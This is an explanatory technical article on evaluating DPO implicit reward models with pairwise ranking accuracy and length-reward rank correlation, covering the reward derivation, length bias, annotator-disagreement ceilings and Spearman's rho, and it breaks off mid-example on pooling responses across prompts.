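# Ranking accuracy and length-reward rank correlation as diagnostics for implicit reward models

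## What is an implicit reward, and why does it need testing?

Pairwise ranking accuracy and length-reward rank correlation are two statistics for checking what a language model has learned from preference data. They apply to models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which adjust a model's probabilities directly on examples of better and worse answers. A response can be scored by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the same model before training, and this score works as a reward. The literature calls the reward implicit because no separate part of the network outputs it.

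The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one that an annotator chose, $y_w$, and one that the annotator rejected, $y_l$. The annotator may be a person or another model. To learn from such pairs one needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It sets the probability of a preference equal to the sigmoid of a difference in reward:

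$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

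An explicit reward model estimates $r$ with a network of its own. In the standard recipe, as described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, engineers take a fine-tuned language model, add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and choose the parameters $\phi$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

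A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train another language model, the policy, to write responses that get high scores. DPO merges the two stages, and the implicit reward follows from the derivation.

### Deriving the DPO reward

The derivation starts from the goal of that second stage. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high expected reward without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen model from which training began:

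$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences between them.

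Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

The reward term can now move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ do not generally sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum repairs that:

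$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

The objective is then to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

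Rafailov and colleagues then run this backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, the partition function. It sums over every response that the model could possibly write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

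$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the explicit reward model's loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The term $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, which equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

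To see the role of $Z(x)$, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $Z(x) \approx 2.79$, and the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The log-ratios are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which equal the true rewards minus $\log Z(x) \approx 1.03$. Subtracting the same constant from each reward preserves the differences between responses but not the absolute values, so the middle response has a slightly negative implicit reward even though its true reward is 1.

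Each prompt has its own unknown offset, so the lost level matters when comparing responses to different prompts, but not when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that their formula can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. The formula can therefore represent both a reward that measures helpfulness and one that counts words. It does not require any preference training either, because the log-ratio between two arbitrary checkpoints also counts as a reward, namely the one for which the later checkpoint would be the optimal policy. The derivation therefore does not show that $\hat r_\theta$ resembles what the annotators cared about, which has to be tested empirically.

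### Three forms of the score

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the whole is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The DPO reward is therefore a sum too, as Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, write it out:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y\rvert}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

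where $\lvert y\rvert$ is the number of tokens. An explicit reward model returns one number for the whole response and has no such built-in sum. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that training raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average. A response of 100 tokens then scores 0.2 and one of 300 tokens scores 0.6, although no token in the longer response did any better. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this growth with length as a known issue in DPO. It is a tendency and not a theorem, since with an average change of −0.02 the longer response would score lower.

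Length normalization, dividing the sum by the number of tokens, removes the purely additive part of the effect. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) also dropped the reference model. They argued that a model generates text from its own probabilities alone, so the training reward should be the average log-probability. The average is needed because every extra token can only lower a summed log-probability. The table gives the three forms that the later sections use.

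| Form | Score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ | Needs a reference model? | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio | $\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | Yes | DPO |
| Mean log-ratio | $\dfrac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | Yes | Length-normalized DPO |
| Average log-probability | $\dfrac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | No | SimPO |

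Only the summed log-ratio follows from the derivation above. Dividing by length changes the objective. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes that its own normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token, while the original objective maximizes the total reward for the response. Practitioners use the normalized version anyway. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, adopted it over both plain DPO and SimPO.

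The scale of $\beta$ differs across the three rows. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default for DPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO in most of their settings. To convert $\beta$ for the mean log-ratio, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) averages the two response lengths in each training pair, takes the median of those averages over the training set, and multiplies the old $\beta$ by it. With a median of 200 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.05 becomes 10. The two versions then give identical reward gaps whenever both responses have the median length. Rescaling $\beta$ when computing scores does not affect rankings, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant preserves their order.

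The same paper shows that a model can be scored with a different form of the implicit reward from the one used in training. The experimenters trained the pilot models in the ordinary way, without normalization, then rescored them with the mean log-ratio. Any reported figure for "the implicit reward" therefore needs its formula stated beside it.

### What the reward is used for

The most direct use of an implicit reward is in training itself. Developers can inspect, retrain or discard an explicit reward model before it shapes a policy. DPO has no such intermediate step, because the policy $\pi_\theta$ is by construction the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. If that reward favors length, the trained model has already shifted probability towards longer responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) add in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that without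 a separate reward model, over-optimization (optimizing a policy too far against a flawed reward) is harder even to define.

People also use the implicit reward to score other data. Qi and colleagues use it to pick training examples. They take a preference-trained model and its earlier checkpoint, compute the implicit reward of both responses in every pair, and keep the pairs with the smallest gap between chosen and rejected. They then train a different model on this subset. They report that training on 10% of the data beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. They argue that a model learns more from near-ties because the DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is 0.5 for a tie but about 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 3.

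That argument assumes that no gaps are negative. But the ranking uses signed gaps, so the pairs in which the scoring model prefers the rejected response come first. Some of these will be informative and some will be labelling mistakes. If the reward favours longer responses, some will be pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter one.

Using an implicit reward to label new training data is riskier, because its errors become labels for the next round and no annotator checks them. The reward scores two sampled responses to a new prompt, the higher-scoring one is labelled "chosen", and the model trains on the result. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could make good use of prompts without human labels by labelling its own responses.

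### Why a low loss is not enough

DPO trains a model to fit preference labels, but a label records only which response won, not why. The winning response usually differs from the losing one in several ways. It may be more accurate, better organized, more polite and longer.

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is factually correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the chosen one is 40 tokens longer. A reward of 2 points for correctness gives a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 per pair. A reward of 0.05 points per token gives the same gap and loss, so the training loss cannot distinguish the two rewards. But on a new pair where the correct answer has 60 tokens and the wrong one has 100, the correctness reward scores the correct answer 2 points higher, while the length reward scores it 2 points lower.

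Park and colleagues found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones in two standard datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These differences of about 5% and 8% are small compared with the spread of lengths within each group. Yet the DPO models trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the datasets. The length bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of the length bias in the trained model, so auditing the data cannot replace testing the reward.

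Judging the finished model's answers is not a sufficient test either, because judges also tend to favor longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, using both the AlpacaEval benchmark and a version that controls for length. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.73 points on the ordinary benchmark and 3.20 on the controlled one. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.47 and 5.10 points. Most of the improvement remained after controlling for length, so DPO did teach these models something besides length. But the control removed between a fifth and a third of the apparent gain, which the ordinary win rate alone would not have shown.

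Two simple statistics test the reward itself. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Length-reward rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of responses by reward matches their ranking by length.

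## How is pairwise ranking accuracy defined, and which ranking does it score?

For a score $r$ and a set $S$ of preference pairs, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{\lvert S\rvert}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) = r(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

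The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So a pair adds 1 if the chosen response scores higher, one half if the scores tie, and 0 if the rejected response scores higher. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Exact ties are rare in a trained model, but at the start of DPO every pair is a tie. The policy and the reference model are still the same network, so all the log-ratios are zero. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) therefore gives every pair a margin of zero at initialization. The untrained model scores 50% if ties get half credit, 0% if the inequality is strict, and 100% if it is "greater than or equal". If a training curve starts at 0% and jumps past 50% in the first few steps, the jump may mostly reflect the tie rule.

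### Chance, ceiling and sampling error

Random guessing has an accuracy of 50% on average, and so does a reward that gives every response the same score. An accuracy well below 50% means that the reward is negatively correlated with the correct ranking. For example, a reward that ranks 24% of pairs correctly would rank 76% correctly if its sign were reversed.

The 50% chance level applies only to pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also tests models on full rankings, using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates four responses to each prompt. A prompt counts as correct only if the model puts all four responses in the right order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 4.2% of the time. None of the paper's models scored above 3.5%, which is poor, but much closer to chance than a comparison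 with 50% would suggest.

At the other end, 100% is usually out of reach because annotators disagree. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, write $\eta$ for the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair to the second. The best possible predictor picks the majority's favourite every time, and its expected accuracy is

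$$P^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta,\, 1-\eta)\big].$$

If half of the pairs split annotators 95 to 5 and the other half split them 60 to 40, the ceiling on ranking accuracy for fresh labels is 77.5%. A large enough model can still score 100% on its training pairs by memorizing their labels, including the minority votes.

A reward can also have a lower maximum accuracy than $P^*$, because it gives each response a single number. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Picking the majority's favourite in each pair would score 70%, but no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A reward can agree with at most two of the three majorities, for an accuracy of about 57%.

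In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured annotator disagreement in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, though in some of these one expert may have called a tie while the other picked a winner. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A reward that perfectly copied the experts would be wrong on that 9.2% when scored against the crowdworkers' labels. Jha regards 9.2% as a floor because comparisons that each group agrees on tend to be the easy ones.

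The ceiling also depends on how people collect the labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports that better instructions raised the rate at which annotators did not disagree from 0.63 to 0.75. Most preference datasets provide one label per pair or only an aggregate, so nobody can compute $P^*$ for them. Without it, an accuracy of 70% could be close to the best achievable or far short of it.

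Sampling error is easier to calculate. With $n$ independent pairs and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. At 70% accuracy, that is about plus or minus 6.4 points with 200 pairs, 2.8 with 1,000, and 0.9 with 10,000. If the test set has several pairs for each prompt, the pairs are not independent and the true interval is wider.

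Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the first is right on 60 of those and the second on 40, their accuracies differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.0 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a margin of about 4 points.

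### Two rankings from one model

A DPO-trained model can rank the same pair in two ways. Write the log-probability gaps between the chosen and rejected response as

$$\Delta_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, which it does when $\Delta_\theta > \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share that the policy's own likelihood ranks correctly, which it does when $\Delta_\theta > 0$. The likelihood measure has a summed version, which compares total log-probabilities, and a length-normalized version, which compares per-token averages.

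These measures can disagree about a single pair, as in this invented example. The log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

| | Chosen (110 tokens) | Rejected (85 tokens) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −120 | −100 | Wrong |
| Policy log-probability, summed | −110 | −102 | Wrong |
| Policy log-probability, average per token | −1.0 | −1.2 | Correct |
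| Log-ratio of policy to reference | +10 | −2 | Correct |

In this example, the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model is 20 nats higher than the chosen response's. Training narrows that gap by 12 nats, so the chosen response is still about 3,000 times less probable than the rejected one under the policy.

Reward accuracy therefore measures how often training increased the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as Wills and colleagues describe it. They point out that both responses may have become less probable. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 5 nats and that of the rejected response falls by 20, the reward ranks the pair correctly, even though training made the model less likely to write the preferred response.

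Chen and colleagues consider likelihood ranking accuracy more important in practice. People generate text by sampling from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a correct ranking by the ratio is of little use if the policy still assigns more probability to the worse response. But they use the measure to study how preference training works, and explicitly do not recommend it for judging a model's quality.

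One reason to use reward accuracy is that the DPO loss trains the implicit reward. Another is that people use the implicit reward to filter or label other data, and the likelihood ranking is irrelevant to that use. Likelihood is also an odd measure of a response's quality, because a good answer can have thousands of equally good wordings that share the probability, while a stock refusal has only a few.

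Length is another problem, because summed likelihood tends to rank the shorter response higher. Chen and colleagues report results for 14 models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit replies and their upvotes. All 14 score between 23.1% and 24.8% with summed likelihood, and between 40.6% and 45.3% when the likelihood is averaged over tokens. GPT-2 and Gemma 7B are unlikely to be equally good at ranking Reddit replies, so the near-identical summed scores more likely reflect how often the preferred reply is the longer one.

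The argument about what the policy would write when sampled supports only the summed log-likelihood, because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. Length distorts the summed version most, and they report both. Meng and colleagues instead treat the average log-likelihood as approximately the quantity that guides generation, since beam search (which keeps several partial responses and extends the best) commonly ranks its candidates by it.

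DPO's reward can rank two responses differently from the policy's likelihood, because the reference terms can shift the responses' scores by different amounts. The rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the reference model gives both responses the same likelihood. For SimPO, whose reward is the average log-probability times a constant, reward accuracy equals length-normalized likelihood ranking accuracy. Some papers treat the two rankings as one. *AMaPO* (2025) defines ranking accuracy by the policy's likelihood, then states that the sign of the training score is equivalent to it for the vast majority of DPO-style methods, though this is not true in general for DPO itself.

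### How low must the loss go?

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$. At the start of training this equals $\log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correctly ranked whenever its loss is below 0.693 by any amount, because $\Delta_\theta$ then exceeds $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

Likelihood ranking asks for something that depends on where the reference model started. Let $c = -\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The loss becomes

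$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta + c)\big).$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta \ge 0$, which is the same as $\beta(\Delta_\theta + c) \ge \beta c$. Since the loss falls as its argument rises, this happens exactly when

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

This is Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Chen and colleagues. The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$, along with the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, when the likelihood ranking flips.

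| Reference model's lead for the rejected response ($c$, nats) | Loss needed for a correct likelihood ranking | Gradient weight at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (favours the chosen response) | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

A lead of 50 nats over 200 tokens is only 0.25 nats per token. A difference in length alone can produce it. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by about 1 nat, a chosen response with 50 extra tokens starts roughly 50 nats behind.

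Such pairs can stay misranked because the gradient weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. They also measured how often three versions of Llama 3 8B, used as reference models, favoured the rejected response on the UltraFeedback training set. Better reference models did so less often, but even the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, did so on about 45% of pairs.

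One should be careful about calling this a failure of training, because the ideal policy makes some of the same mistakes. If a proportion $\alpha$ of annotators prefers the chosen response, a policy that optimizes the objective perfectly has

$$\Delta_{\pi^*} = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and three in four annotators preferring the chosen response, the second term is 11 nats. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 10 nats, the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly, but if it favors the rejected response by 50, the ideal policy still ranks that response 39 nats higher. The reward ranking is correct in both cases.

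Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see this as a gap in DPO's derivation, which they say assumes that the optimal policy gives preferred responses more probability. Their claim seems too strong, because the derivation needs only reward differences, and $\beta(\Delta_{\pi^*} - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$ equals the true difference whatever the sign of $\Delta_{\pi^*}$. Their result does establish that a policy can lower its DPO loss and improve on the reference model while still favouring the rejected response.

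Researchers have therefore changed the objective to correct the likelihood ranking. Yuan and colleagues replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so that a reference model that ranks the rejected response higher counts as neutral. In the 50-nat example, the loss would then stay above 0.693 until the policy itself ranked the chosen response higher. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the reference model's most predictable response. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response the higher likelihood.

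### The evidence from 2024

Chen and colleagues measured likelihood rankings in open models of the Llama 2 generation, sampling 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. They found that most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy between 47% and 53% is compatible with guessing. Nearly every length-normalized result on the test split of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues falls in that range.

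One exception was a synthetic dataset of instructions and paired answers, on which most of the 7-billion-parameter models ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly after length normalization. Another was the training split of Stanford Human Preferences, on which two preference-tuned models reached 60%.

Preference training made no meaningful difference to these scores. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has several human labels for each comparison, Zephyr 7B's length-normalized accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after it. Tülu 2 7B's went from 53.2% to 53.4%.

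The same paper computed an idealized accuracy to find out how well these models could have done. This is the score of a policy that optimizes the objective perfectly on true annotator proportions. Computing it from the formula for $\Delta_{\pi^*}$ above requires several votes per pair, which is why the paper used AlpacaFarm. Not every model's $\beta$ was known, so the paper tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range.

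| Model | Observed, length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized | Observed, summed | Idealized, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

Chen and colleagues call the difference between observed and idealized accuracy the alignment gap. It ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points when measured against the median idealized accuracy. These comparisons exclude pairs that annotators rated as ties. When Chen and colleagues included the ties, and counted one as correct only if the model gave both responses nearly equal likelihood, Zephyr's length-normalized accuracy fell from 54% to 42%.

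The summed idealized figures look too high. At $\beta = 10$, the formula shifts the log-likelihood difference of a unanimous pair by only about 0.7 nats, so the ideal policy should rank pairs almost exactly as the reference model does. Tülu 2 7B before DPO ranks 42% of pairs correctly by summed likelihood, yet the lowest idealized value for its DPO version is 91%. Both figures can be right only if the summed log-likelihoods in about half of all pairs are within 0.7 nats of each other, which is very unlikely for responses dozens of tokens long. The length-normalized figures don't have this problem, because differences in average log-probability often are that small. The 59-point gap is somewhat suspect because it comes from the summed column.

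The training experiment in the same paper is better evidence because it follows individual pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using three random seeds for each. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margin grew, even on most pairs that the policy still ranked wrongly. But when validation loss reached its minimum, where one would normally stop training, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings. Likelihood ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

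The theorem predicts this for pairs with a large $c$. The pairs hardest to learn were also much longer than the easy ones. Gaps in summed log-probability accumulate over tokens, so long responses tend to have larger gaps to close. The experiment covers one dataset and models that are now old, so the 10% figure should not be applied to current systems. The algebra behind it still applies wherever developers use the standard DPO loss.

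Meng and colleagues found a similar split with a different dataset and length-normalized likelihoods. They sorted UltraFeedback training pairs into a two-by-two table by whether the DPO reward ranked each pair correctly and whether the policy's average log-likelihood did. Among the pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the average log-likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly, so a correct reward ranking gave almost no information about the likelihood ranking. The bias of summed likelihood against long responses cannot explain this, because they divided by length.

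A model whose implicit reward ranks responses perfectly may still be unable to generate good ones. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to tell whether a sequence of points forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a graph once. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model generated no valid cycles. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever the trained model's probability, divided by the reference model's, is higher for the correct answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward margin of 0.2, their theorem allows perfect ranking even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^2$, about 7.4. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need over a hundred million.

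### When length and quality go together

Longer answers are often more complete, so annotators may choose them for good reasons. This preference for length makes every accuracy figure harder to interpret, and it can push likelihood ranking accuracy and reward accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose each token has a log-probability of −1.02 under the reference model and −1.00 after training, and the chosen response has 150 tokens while the rejected one has 100. After training, the chosen response's summed log-likelihood is 50 nats lower than the rejected one's. Its summed log-ratio is 3, compared with 2 for the rejected response, so its reward is higher. On a dataset of such pairs, length alone would give the model a likelihood ranking accuracy of 0% and a reward accuracy of 100%.

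High reward accuracy on held-out pairs shows that the score separates chosen from rejected responses in similar data, so the reward has learned something from the labels. Like a low loss, it does not show which feature of the responses the score follows. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 700 of 1,000 test pairs and shorter in the other 300. A reward that ranks 75% of each group correctly has an accuracy of 75%. So does a reward that ranks 95% of the first group and only 28% of the second correctly, but that reward is mostly measuring length. Testing on more pairs from the same source would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two rewards.

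## How is the correlation between length and reward computed?

Length-reward rank correlation ignores the preference labels and needs only the length and reward of each response. The usual coefficient is Spearman's rho. To compute it, rank the responses from shortest to longest, rank them again from lowest reward to highest, and take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

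where $a_i$ is the rank of response $i$ by length and $b_i$ its rank by reward. Tied responses share the average of the ranks they cover, so two responses tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. The result runs from −1 (the longer response always has the lower reward) to +1 (it always has the higher one).

Without ties there is a shorter formula. Both sets of ranks then contain the numbers 1 to $n$, so both have variance $(n^2-1)/12$. The average squared difference between them is twice that variance minus twice their covariance. Solving for the covariance and dividing by the variance gives

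$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad d_i = a_i - b_i.$$

Token counts are whole numbers and often tie, so the general formula is safer to program. Both versions depend only on the order of the values, so replacing length with its logarithm leaves rho unchanged.

### Alternatives to rho

Pearson's $r$ applies the same formula to the raw lengths and rewards, and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. $R^2$ from a linear fit of reward on length is $r$ squared, the share of the variance in reward that the line accounts for. Kendall's tau is the share of response pairs in which the longer response has the higher reward, minus the share in which it has the lower one. The table shows all four measures for small invented datasets, using the tau-b version of Kendall's coefficient, which adjusts for ties.

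| Lengths and rewards | $\rho$ | $r$ | $R^2$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises ever more slowly: lengths 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600; reward = 2 − 100/length | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Reward rises, then stays flat: lengths 100 to 800 in steps of 100; rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Reward rises, then falls: lengths 100 to 500 in steps of 100; rewards 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
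| One extreme response: lengths 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 2,000; rewards 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 30 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the longer response always has the higher reward, yet $r$ is only 0.67 because the relationship is nonlinear. Taking the logarithm of length raises $r$ to 0.91, although the rewards are unchanged. In the bottom row, $r$ is 0.99 almost entirely because of a single long response. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, object to Pearson's coefficient because it depends on a choice of scale that is often arbitrary and is sensitive to skew and extreme values.

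$R^2$ has the same weaknesses and also doesn't show the correlation's sign. A value of 0.36 fits both $r = 0.6$ and $r = -0.6$, so readers of the $R^2$ values that Park and colleagues report for DPO also need the slope. Tau is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.33 means that the longer response has the higher reward in two thirds of comparisons. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so tau values shouldn't be compared with rho values.

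Rho can also miss how reward varies with length. In the second row, rho is 0.87 even though extra length adds no reward beyond 400 tokens. In the third, it is zero although the reward clearly depends on length. A scatter plot, or a separate rho for each band of lengths, would show both patterns.

Rho also doesn't measure how much rewards differ. A few steps into DPO training, rho can already be 0.9 even when rewards differ by no more than 0.001. The slope, in reward per 100 tokens, shows whether the effect is large enough to matter. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) squares rho as a rough measure of variance explained among the ranks, so a rho of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

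### Pooling responses to different prompts

Putting the responses to all prompts into one list can reverse the sign of the correlation, although it is the simplest way to get a large sample. Suppose prompt A asks for a definition and prompt B asks for an essay, and each has two responses.

| Prompt | Length | Reward | Reward after subtracting 5.5 from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | 1 |
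| B | 400 | 6 | 0.5 |
| B | 500 | 5 | −0.5 |

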